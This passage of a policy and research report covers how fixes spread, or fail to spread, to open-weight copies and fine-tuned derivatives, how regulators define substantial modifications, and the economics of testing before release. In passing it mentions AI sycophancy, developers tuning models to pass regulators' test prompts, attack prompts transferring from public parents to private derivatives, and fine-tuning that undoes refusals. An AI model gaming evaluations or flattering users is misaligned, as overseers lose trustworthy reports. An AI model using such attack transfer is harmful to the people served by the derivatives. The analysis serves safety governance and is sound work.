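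None of this shows how many users move to a corrected version. Comparing downloads of a model's old and new versions after a correction could help estimate that, but the results would be hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that many downloads of old models come from automatic software rather than people. The program vLLM, for example, fetches a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing. To filter out such traffic, many of their analyses count only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. This makes sense for measuring popularity, but it discards most of the evidence about people who stay on an old version. Upload dates can also mislead, because old models are sometimes uploaded again. Two uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranked second and fifth among models uploaded in the year to August 2025.

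Download counts also don't show how many people fetched a faulty model once and have run it ever since, and those users matter most here. A survey of running systems would be more informative. One internet scan found 155,423 publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Repeated scans could in principle record which version of a model each copy offers.

### Copies that break in the making

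A copy can also have a fault that the original never had. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 ready-made files of models that can write code, nearly all of them quantised, from Ollama's official library. Patodiya gave each file 15 short programming tasks, then gave the files that did very badly all 164 tasks of a standard test. Seven files, or 2.3% of the 305, solved at most six of the 164 tasks. All seven were heavily compressed versions of models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the failure rate among the 48 files of that kind was 14.6%.

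Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the rounding had ruined the models, not file corruption. The rounding had treated all errors alike. A more careful method first runs sample text through the model and uses the results, called an importance matrix, to see which rounding errors matter most. With this step, the most compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 106 to 113 tasks instead of 0, not far below the 132 solved by the library's 4-bit version. A smaller Qwen model worked even without the importance matrix, so users can't tell from the compression method alone whether a file will work.

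Qwen's developers could not have fixed this by correcting their weights, because nothing was wrong with them. Ollama could have replaced the files in its library, but it served the five unchanged from August to October 2026, with no warning on their pages. One of the five, a version of Phi-3.5-mini, had also been uploaded to Hugging Face three times. Two of those uploads were identical files under unrelated names, and the third had the same weights in a slightly different file. Replacing Ollama's copy would not have changed those three.

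Some faulty copies are easier to repair. Two popular Hugging Face files of deepseek-coder-6.7B lacked the template that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Without it, they solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. After Patodiya supplied the correct template, they solved 98 and 101. Anyone running these files could add the template without changing the weights.

An older fault gives some idea of how slowly a fix can spread. In 2024, the maintainers of llama.cpp, the software on which Ollama is built, found that many files made with their converter split text into tokens incorrectly. They fixed the converter, but somebody still had to convert each existing file again. Two years later, 26 of the 305 files in Ollama's library still lacked the setting that the fix had added. Twelve of these, all versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, did badly on the programming tasks. The other 14 worked, and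 Patodiya doesn't settle what caused the failures. These counts don't show how many files were corrected, because some of the other 279 may have been made after the fix and never needed it.

### What a derivative inherits

Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's weights to produce better answers on new examples, so a fault unrelated to those examples is likely to stay. Bengio and colleagues mention vulnerability to attacks and the ability to evade monitoring as flaws that developers can inherit with a model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that attack prompts developed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. An attacker can therefore practise on the public parent before attacking a company's private derivative.

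*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this the propagation of flaws. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together. They worry that many applications depend on a few base models, so one flaw can make them all fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 clinics use products built on ten base models in equal numbers. A fault in one model affects about 100 clinics, and the others may notice that their answers differ. If all the products share one base model, the fault affects all 1,000, and comparing answers between clinics won't reveal it.

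A derivative misses later fixes because nothing connects it to its parent once the copy exists. Ordinary programs often keep shared code in a separate library, which a user can update without changing the rest. A fully fine-tuned model has no such division, because each weight combines the parent's value with the change from the new training. Low-rank adapters are a partial exception. If the maker of a derivative publishes the adapter as a separate file, users can load it on top of the corrected parent, though they still have to check that the combination works.

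A derivative doesn't always inherit its parent's faults, because further training can strengthen or weaken almost any behavior. In Han and Takahashi's tests, one fine-tune from the Llama-3.2-1B family scored 29.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-following version at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, while another scored 16.2 points higher. A known fault in the parent is still a good reason to test the derivative.

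### Finding the descendants

A developer who wants to warn the makers of derivatives first has to find them, but the tags on Hugging Face are voluntary. If the weights of the original model and a possible derivative are both public, a program can compare them. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method, MoTHer, that links models with similar weights and uses the distribution of the weights to infer which model came first. Comparing weights doesn't work for a derivative that a company offers only through an API.

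Ogawa and colleagues therefore use only the probabilities that a model gives to a text. Fine-tuning on legal questions, for example, raises the probability of the correct answers to those questions, and a model fine-tuned from the result should keep most of the increase. For each task τ, they calculate

δ_τ(f → m) = average over examples of [ S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y) ]

where S_m(x, y) is the average log probability per token that model m gives to the answer y after the question x. If f is the parent of m, the difference should be large for the one task on which somebody trained m and close to zero for all the others.

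Suppose a base model averages −2.0 on both legal and medical answers. Model A averages −1.2 on legal answers and −2.0 on medical ones, while model B averages −1.3 and −1.1. B scores 0.7 higher than the base model on law and 0.9 higher on medicine. Compared with A, B scores 0.1 lower on law and 0.9 higher on medicine. B differs much from A on only one task, so A is probably B's parent. The method scores every possible pair this way and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

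On 25 small trees, it identified the right parent for 74% of the models, while guessing would get about 17% in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the method the root of each tree, a list of all the fine-tuning tasks and examples from the training data. The trees also had no missing models and no models made by merging two others. Accuracy would probably be lower on Hugging Face, where an intermediate model may be missing and nobody may know what data a derivative was trained on.

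A developer who wants to pass on a fix only needs to know whether a given model descends from the faulty one, so it doesn't need the whole tree. Model Provenance Testing, another earlier method that Ogawa and colleagues describe, compares two models' next-token predictions to test whether they are related. The test doesn't show which came first, but developers know when they released their own models.

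### Warnings and registers of known faults

A hub such as Hugging Face could show a warning on the page of every model that lists the faulty one as its parent. People who visit the page would see it, but those who downloaded the model last year or whose software fetches it automatically would not. Copies under new names would probably lack the warning too, since Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on a model's use often get lost when somebody re-uploads a derivative.

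A public database of faults could help people who never look at the model's page again. Software vulnerability databases already list each vulnerability with the versions it affects. For a model, an entry could give the content hash of the faulty weights, prompts that reveal the fault and the name of the corrected version. The hash would identify only exact copies. For the Phi-3.5-mini file, hashes identified only two of the three duplicates, and Patodiya found the third by comparing the weights. The prompts would be more useful, because anyone could run them on their own copy without knowing where it came from.

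Publishing the prompts is risky if attackers can exploit the fault. With ordinary software, people who find a vulnerability often keep the details secret until a patch is out and users have had time to install it. Waiting achieves less with open-weight models because many copies may never get the patch. A sensible compromise might be to immediately publish the test for a fault like bad medical advice, but share the prompts for a serious jailbreak only with hosts and known makers of derivatives.

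Tse and colleagues recommend that after releasing a model, developers watch for misuse of comparable hosted models, since people may be misusing downloaded copies in the same way. Developers should also monitor derivatives on public hubs and take part in shared systems for early warnings and incident response. Tse and colleagues add that firms that adapt, host or deploy a model need their own risk procedures, because the developer's don't come with the weights. If a model turns out after release to be unacceptably dangerous, their framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses".

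These recommendations are much more specific about tracing copies than about repairing them. The framework's post-deployment measures cover identifying a model's ancestry, marking AI-generated content and controlling access through distribution platforms. None of them delivers a fix to an existing copy. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

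### Shipping a small patch

A developer can make a correction easier to adopt by publishing it as a small file, such as the learned prefix of Arif and colleagues. This also lets a vendor pass on the behaviour of a safer model without releasing that model. But to fix a derivative, a prefix trained for the parent model has to work with weights that the derivative's maker has changed.

Han and Takahashi designed their Safety Direction Adapter for this situation. They imagine a library with one patch for each family of models. An operator using a fine-tuned model would look up its family, load the patch, and could remove it if it caused trouble. On average, fine-tunes from the Llama-3.2-1B family had lost 4.2 points across the four qualities the researchers measured, and the patch recovered 2.3 of them, or about 55%. For fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B, it recovered about 36% of the loss.

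The Qwen result shows a weakness of sending everyone the same patch. The Qwen fine-tunes had mainly become worse at answering harmless requests, with a drop of 20.1 points, which a patch that strengthens refusals isn't meant to repair. On average, they had not become less safe. Fine-tunes in one family can also differ a lot internally. Han and Takahashi compared the direction that represents refusal in each fine-tune with the corresponding direction in the official model. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the Llama fine-tunes scored from 0.18 to 1.00. The score didn't predict how much a model had deteriorated, so operators have to test the models to find out which ones need the patch.

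Li and colleagues got better results by training a patch on progressively damaged copies, but they fine-tuned the test models themselves. Han and Takahashi used models that other people had published.

### Adding the parent's correction to a derivative

When the parent has a corrected version, the maker of a derivative can try to transfer the correction by subtracting the faulty parent's weights from the corrected parent's and adding the difference to the derivative's. In a model with only two weights, for example, the faulty parent might have (1.0, 2.0) and the corrected parent (1.0, 1.5), so the correction is (0.0, −0.5). If a derivative fine-tuned from the faulty parent has (1.3, 2.1), adding the correction gives (1.3, 1.6).

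The same result comes from starting with the corrected parent. Fine-tuning changed the original parent's weights by (0.3, 0.1), and adding this to (1.0, 1.5) also gives (1.3, 1.6). In general,

θ_derivative + (θ_corrected − θ_parent) = θ_corrected + (θ_derivative − θ_parent)

Experiments that move old fine-tuning onto a new version of the parent are therefore also evidence about moving a correction to a derivative.

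Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on Mistral-7B in *PortLLM*. They imitated an update by training the model further on a general collection of instructions. Then they took adapters that had been trained for particular tasks on the old version and added them to the updated one. The table shows accuracy on four of their seven tasks.

| Task | Updated model alone | Fine-tuned again after the update | Old fine-tuning added |
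|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.5% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 75.1% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.1% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.2% | 35.0% | 41.3% |

The transfer did almost as well as new training on three of these tasks and better on the fourth, and it required no training compute. Khan and colleagues explain this by noting that the difference between the old and new fine-tuning is small compared with the whole model, 79 to 194 times smaller by one measure. This argument is weak because any fine-tuning with a small adapter is tiny compared with the whole model, so even completely wrong fine-tuning could pass the test. Khan and colleagues should have compared the difference with the size of the fine-tuning itself. The accuracy figures are better evidence than this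 size comparison.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, found when the method fails. They treated five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as successive versions. They fine-tuned each on mathematics problems, then transferred the fine-tuning from one to another. Here are three of the GSM8K results with the final checkpoint as the target.

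| Fine-tuning came from | Derivative before the transfer | After the transfer | Final checkpoint fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle of the second training stage | 75.7% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| The end of the first stage | 60.4% | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| Early in the first stage | 45.1% | 19.6% | 75.5% |

The transfer worked as well as fine-tuning again between neighbouring versions, but between distant ones it left the final checkpoint scoring below the 65.5% it reached without any fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two versions need to be linearly connected, meaning that models whose weights lie on a straight line between them also work well. A correction for a single fault should usually change the parent much less than a whole stage of pretraining does, so it should be one of the easier cases.

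They also tried the method on real releases, fine-tuning Llama 3.0 for Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish and moving each result to Llama 3.1. On a test of general knowledge, the Malagasy version improved from 30.8% to 32.3% and the Sinhala version from 29.0% to 32.3%, while the Turkish version stayed at 43.2%. But Llama 3.1 already scored 33.0% in Sinhala without the method, so a user of the Sinhala version would have done slightly better by switching to Llama 3.1 itself.

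Both groups measured performance on ordinary tasks. Neither checked whether a fault corrected in the parent also disappeared from the derivative, and it might not. In the example with two weights, suppose the fault appears whenever the second weight is above 1.55. The corrected parent, at 1.5, is free of it, but the repaired derivative, at 1.6, still has it because its own fine-tuning added 0.1. Whoever applies the correction has to test the derivative for the fault as well as on its intended tasks.

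Some derivatives need a different calculation. If somebody averaged a faulty model with one that lacked the fault, the merged model needs half the correction, or −0.25 for the second weight. Rounding may erase a small correction in a quantised copy, so it's safer to correct the full-precision model and quantise it again. The subtraction is impossible if the new version has a different number of layers. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) suggests removing layers from the larger model or repeating the last layer of the smaller one, and warns that users should validate the result for biases and errors. A corrected version of the same model will normally have the same number of layers, so this problem arises mainly when a developer fixes a fault only in the next generation.

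### What outsiders can repair

Open weights also let other people find and fix faults. Tse and colleagues credit openness with several benefits, including local use of sensitive data, adaptation to neglected languages and a wider distribution of power over AI. The most relevant benefit here is that outsiders can audit a model thoroughly, attack it with the tools a real attacker would use, and do research that requires the weights. The framework cites the argument that bias and security flaws are found and patched sooner in open models, but adds that this depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has an interest in this argument.

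Patodiya's study shows outsiders diagnosing and repairing open-weight models. In the first version, Patodiya attributed the broken files to faulty conversion. A GitHub user called mitoyosh then reproduced one of the failures on another computer and suggested that the files lacked calibration, the step that produces an importance matrix. Patodiya rebuilt the files, found that calibration at least partly repaired four of the five, and published a tool that screens a file in about 30 seconds. None of this required permission from Ollama or the models' developers. With a hosted model, outsiders could only have reported the bad answers and waited. But anyone who downloaded one of the five files from Ollama's library that October still got a model that solved none of the 164 tasks.

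## When a change is large enough to require new tests

Patodiya did not need permission to rebuild a broken open-weight model, but a company that changes a large hosted model may have to reassess its risks, update its documentation or publish a report, depending on the size of the change. A change that triggers such duties under a given rule is a substantial modification. Europe, California and New York set different thresholds, and they often leave the developer to judge whether an update meets them.

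### Ways to measure a change

A regulator could measure a change by the computing power used to make it. The developer knows this figure in advance, but it is a poor guide to the change's effect. Suppose a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, in three passes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the number of weights stays the same, so the fine-tuning takes 1.5 million ÷ 15 trillion, or one ten-millionth, of the original compute. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning this small can undo a model's refusals. Editing a system prompt can also change a model's behavior, and it takes no training compute.

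Capability is closer to what regulators worry about, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A rule might require new safety tests if the model's score on a set of benchmarks moves by more than five points. The developer would then have to run the benchmarks to find out whether the safety tests are required, so the benchmarks should take little effort to run. Average scores can also hide large changes, as they did in Cacioli's comparison of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

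Comparing the old and new versions' answers to many prompts would reveal changes in behaviour, including tone and refusals. But it wouldn't show whether a change was good or bad, and an update that only made every answer shorter would look like a large modification.

A rule can also require new tests whenever certain components change, such as the system prompt or the classifiers, without measuring the change. This is simple to apply, but it treats a corrected spelling mistake in a prompt the same as the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler.

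### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

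The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so the provider's own updates never create a new model, however large they are. The provider must still keep the documentation current. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, which may include more thorough checks at regular intervals and before "key decisions". The Commission doesn't specify how large an update must be to count as a key decision, so a provider can't be sure whether a given round of retraining needs the more thorough checks or a routine one.

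Different rules apply when someone else modifies the model. That person or company becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses

C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is training compute. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Above the threshold, the modifier's documentation need only cover the modification, but anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on the systemic-risk duties too. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not. Abraham and Bucknall place this threshold under Article 25 of the Act, but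 that article concerns high-risk systems. The European Commission relies instead on two passages in the Act's preamble.

The Commission set the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and so should test how easily a little fine-tuning makes a model dangerous before releasing the model's weights, though the Commission does not spell out that duty.

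The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, has a more explicit rule for updates. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer could undermine it. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

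The Code's rule covers a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, but only where they affect systemic risk. A sample framework from the evaluation organisation METR (2025), drawn mainly from the Code, has four main risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An update that makes a model worse at law would not fall into any of them.

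### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Under section 22757.12 of the *Business and Professions Code*, a developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The National Law Review lists the law's reporting duties as already in effect.

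*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's full text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, defines twelve terms but not "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial. The bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so developers can set a high threshold. But the law requires them to follow their own framework, so the state can hold them to whatever threshold they publish. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports but don't have to explain how they decide.

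The law requires a new report, but not necessarily new tests. A large developer summarises the assessments that its own framework calls for, so if the framework calls for none after a particular update, there may be little to summarise. AGORA's text also limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but the list of terms it must review does not include "substantially modified".

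New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses the phrase "substantially modified". The governor signed amendments to the act on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so as of December 2026 it doesn't yet require anything of developers. New York is creating an office that can issue rules under the act and could presumably define the phrase without new legislation. Anthropic has also used the phrase in a proposal for a federal law that would make developers update their system cards after substantial modifications.

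### What developers have promised

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a newly deployed model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk.

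The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers updates that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include new deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

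All three companies mainly ask whether the model has become more capable. That makes sense for weapons and cyberattacks, but it misses updates that change a model's manner without adding to its abilities. The companies also answer the question themselves, even though a yes can bring expensive obligations. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as one reason Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The new rule for updates only requires the company to publish an analysis, which gives it less reason to avoid the declaration but also means the declaration achieves less.

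### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each tied to its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation under the AI Act, and possibly a new legal classification |
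| Drift | A measurable change in answers across a large set of prompts, for example in how often they follow a required format | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, thinking budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

This approach matches the effort to the change better than one vague threshold. A prompt edit needs an entry in a log, while a model that has learned to design pathogens needs a full evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify how large a shift must be to require new tests, because that depends on which behaviours people care about.

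The paper also raises an objection to its own proposal, that developers may tune a model to the test set. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 prompts and requires new documentation if more than 50 answers change materially. A developer could train the new version to repeat the old answers to those prompts, even though a fifth of its answers to other prompts change. A team can also tune to the test without intending to cheat, by trying ten candidate models and releasing the one with the fewest changed answers.

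Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders test with secret ones, but they acknowledge that neither would solve the problem completely. With a hosted model, secret prompts also stop being secret once they are used, because the host receives every prompt the tester sends.

### Five changes under each rule

The table applies the rules to five changes, assuming the original model is large enough to be covered. The EU and state duties began after OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the first row shows how the rules would apply to a similar update from OpenAI. The state column includes New York's act as it will apply from January.

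| Change | EU rules | California and New York | Developers' frameworks | Abraham and Bucknall's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 GPT-4o update | Updated documentation; new risk assessment doubtful | Doubtful, since the developer sets the bar | Probably not caught | Probably drift |
| System prompt edit | Only if it materially affects systemic risk | Probably not caught | Rarely caught | Component |
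| Classifier change | New assessment if it materially weakens safeguards | Doubtful | Anthropic reports noteworthy changes | Component, and capability if refusals change enough |
| Quantisation by a host | Not caught | Not caught if the company only hosts | Not caught | Drift or capability, if the effect is large enough |
| Small fine-tune of an open-weight model | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not yet covered |

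Under the EU rules, OpenAI would have to document the GPT-4o update, because providers must document how they train and test their models. It would need a new risk assessment under the Code only if the flattery materially affected a systemic risk. Harmful manipulation is the closest category, but the Code describes it as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which fits accidental flattery poorly. In California, it is unclear whether GPT-4o would count as a frontier model, since OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute. OpenAI had issued its own framework nine days before the rollout began, but the update added no dangerous new capability that would fall under it.

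The drift trigger would probably have caught the update, since users noticed the difference within two days. But the trigger only requires new documentation, so OpenAI could have described the change and released it anyway. None of these rules would clearly have made the company test for sycophancy.

A system prompt edit raises the question of whether the prompt is part of the model. California's law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and a lawyer could argue that this includes the prompt. A narrower reading is probably better, because the modifications the law lists when counting compute are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The component trigger avoids the question by covering every edit the developer knows about. But xAI brought back Grok's outdated instructions by accident, so it could not have logged the change until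 it noticed the damage.

Changing a classifier can matter more for catastrophic risk than retraining the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, many more biology questions reached its stronger model, though the weights stayed the same. This change probably doesn't make Fable 5 a "substantially modified version" under California law. The state also requires developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but a company can retrain a classifier without changing its framework. Anthropic's own policy does cover such a change if it is noteworthy, generally through the next risk report, which may be months away.

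Quantisation takes almost no compute, so a host that rounds another company's weights stays far below the EU's threshold, even though rounding can bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. In New York, companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and California's definition has the same effect. The position is less clear for a host that has also trained its own frontier model, because both states require a report when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", without specifying that the model must be its own. Abraham and Bucknall don't include quantisation in their list of components, so under their proposal someone would have to measure its effect.

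None of these rules covers the small fine-tune of an open-weight model. In the earlier example, the fine-tune uses one ten-millionth of the original compute, far below the EU's threshold of one third. The state laws apply only to those who themselves use enough compute to train a frontier model. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work. The rules may apply differently if a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, because the host controls the weights, which the European Commission considers an important factor in deciding who made a modification.

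### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that improves after release. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

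Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, makers should describe the changes they plan, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of bleeds and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy scans. If the new version finds 384 of 400 bleeds (96%) and raises 80 false alarms on 1,000 healthy scans (8%), the maker can release it. If it finds only 376 bleeds (94%), the maker has to keep the old version. Teaching the program to detect tumours would change its intended use and require a new application.

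The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change that the provider planned and documented for the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification. The provision doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Developers of those models could still borrow the practice of setting pass marks before they see the results. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided whether to trust its user data or its testers only after seeing the results. A plan based on its own Model Spec would have included a limit on sycophancy, and so a test for it. The practice suits classifier updates especially well because a developer can state in advance how many attacks may get through and how many harmless requests may be blocked. A host could do the same for quantisation by setting a maximum negative flip rate for each level of precision.

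The FDA's limit on intended use would be much harder to apply to general-purpose models. The brain-scan program has one use, while a general-purpose model may answer questions about drug doses, contracts and poetry. A plan with pass marks for every use would be impossibly long, and a shorter one would miss faults that nobody had thought of. Neither the EU nor the two states require a regulator to authorise a general-purpose model before release, so there is also no approval to build on. A developer's plan would amount to a published promise, much like the frameworks that California already requires. It would also need an exception for urgent patches, because it could not list jailbreaks that have yet to be discovered.

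A company that builds a medical device on someone else's hosted model can plan changes to its own prompt, but it can't describe or assess the host's next snapshot before the host has made it. The company can pin the current snapshot until the host retires it, which Anthropic may do only 60 days after announcing the retirement. If the replacement needs new clearance, that is probably too little time, because the FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days of review.

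## Economic models of releasing early and repairing later

The law requires developers to test some changes, but most testing is voluntary, and a developer can also release a model early and repair what goes wrong. Economists studied this choice long before chatbots existed, because sellers of ordinary software can also repair it after the sale. Their economic models explain when cheap repair leads sellers to test less and when that is bad for everyone else.

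### When testing pays

Suppose a new model has a serious fault with probability 0.2. If the developer releases it, the fault does $2 million of harm a day for 4 days, until the developer repairs it. The developer bears half of the harm through refunds, lost customers and legal claims, and other people bear the rest. Testing before release costs $1 million, including the cost of the delay. Assume that it always finds the fault, and that correcting the fault before release costs nothing extra. The developer then saves money by testing if

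C < p (R + s h d)

where C is the cost of testing, p the probability of a fault, R the cost of repairing it after release, s the developer's share of the harm, h the harm per day and d the number of days.

If the repair costs $3 million, releasing the model untested costs the developer 0.2 × (3 + 4) = $1.4 million on average, so it tests first. If the repair costs only $0.1 million, that average falls to 0.2 × (0.1 + 4) = $0.82 million, and the developer releases the model untested. But the expected cost to everyone, including the developer, is then 0.2 × (0.1 + 8) = $1.62 million, which is more than the test would have cost.

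The speed of the repair matters as well as its price. With the $0.1 million repair, testing is worthwhile for the developer if the harm lasts more than 4.9 days, counted from release. A fault that takes weeks to trace can therefore be expensive even if the repair is a single line in a prompt.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so they may keep causing harm long after the developer has a correction. If the harm lasts 100 days instead of 4, it totals $200 million. The developer then has good reason to test if it bears half of that amount, but not if it bears only 1%.

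| Repair cost | Days of harm | Developer's share | Expected cost to developer if untested | Expected cost to everyone if untested | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | 4 | 50% | $1.4m | $2.2m | Test |
| $0.1m | 4 | 50% | $0.82m | $1.62m | Release |
| $0.1m | 100 | 50% | $20.02m | $40.02m | Test |
| $0.1m | 100 | 1% | $0.42m | $40.02m | Release |

In the 100-day case, testing pays off for the developer only if the developer bears at least 2.45% of the harm, compared with about 61% in the 4-day case. An open-weight developer may bear less than 2.45%, because the harm falls mainly on the people who run the copies and those they serve.

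Two of the assumptions may make testing look better than it is. If the tests find only half of such faults, they save the developer half as much. Even with the $3 million repair, that is only $0.7 million, less than the tests cost, so the developer would skip them. And if correcting the fault before release also costs $3 million, the developer pays that sum whether or not it tests. Testing can then save at most 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million of harm, which is also less than it costs.

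### Cheap repair and early release

A carmaker that recalls cars to replace a $100 part pays $100 per car. A software company that spends $100,000 writing a patch pays $100 per customer if it has 1,000 customers and 10 cents if it has a million, since sending out another copy costs almost nothing. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) uses this difference to model a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards.

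Because the cost of a patch is fixed, a software company has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later, when it has more customers. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods would, and invests more in repairs after the sale. In the market for physical goods, the number of customers does not affect quality.

Arora and colleagues conclude that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Customers lose out while they wait for a useful product, but a seller that can't charge them for the full value of getting it sooner has too little reason to hurry.

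The earlier calculation can also include the users' loss from waiting. With the $3 million repair, the developer tests, because $1 million is less than $1.4 million. If the delay also costs users $1.5 million, testing costs everyone $2.5 million in total, while releasing untested costs $2.2 million, so the developer is being too careful. In the earlier case, with the $0.1 million repair and no loss from waiting, it was too careless. Whether a company releases too early or too late depends on whether it ignores more of the harm from faults or more of the users' loss from waiting.

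For AI, the larger omission from these models may be harm to people who are not customers. When a faulty spreadsheet program hurts only its buyers, the seller bears part of the damage through lost sales. August and Niculescu (2013) note in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that sales in Arora and colleagues' model depend on the release date and the level of patching. The victim of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot may never have been the developer's customer, so the damage need not reduce the developer's sales.

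In a working paper from three years before the published version, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second company to the model. With competition, the company whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better repairs afterwards. Several companies sell leading AI models, so the two-company model probably describes them better than the monopoly model does. The monopolist in the model releases too late, so companies that release earlier because of competition are not necessarily releasing too early.

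### Users as testers

An early release also lets users find bugs. August and Niculescu describe the process by

dD/dt = α(t) × (B − D(t))

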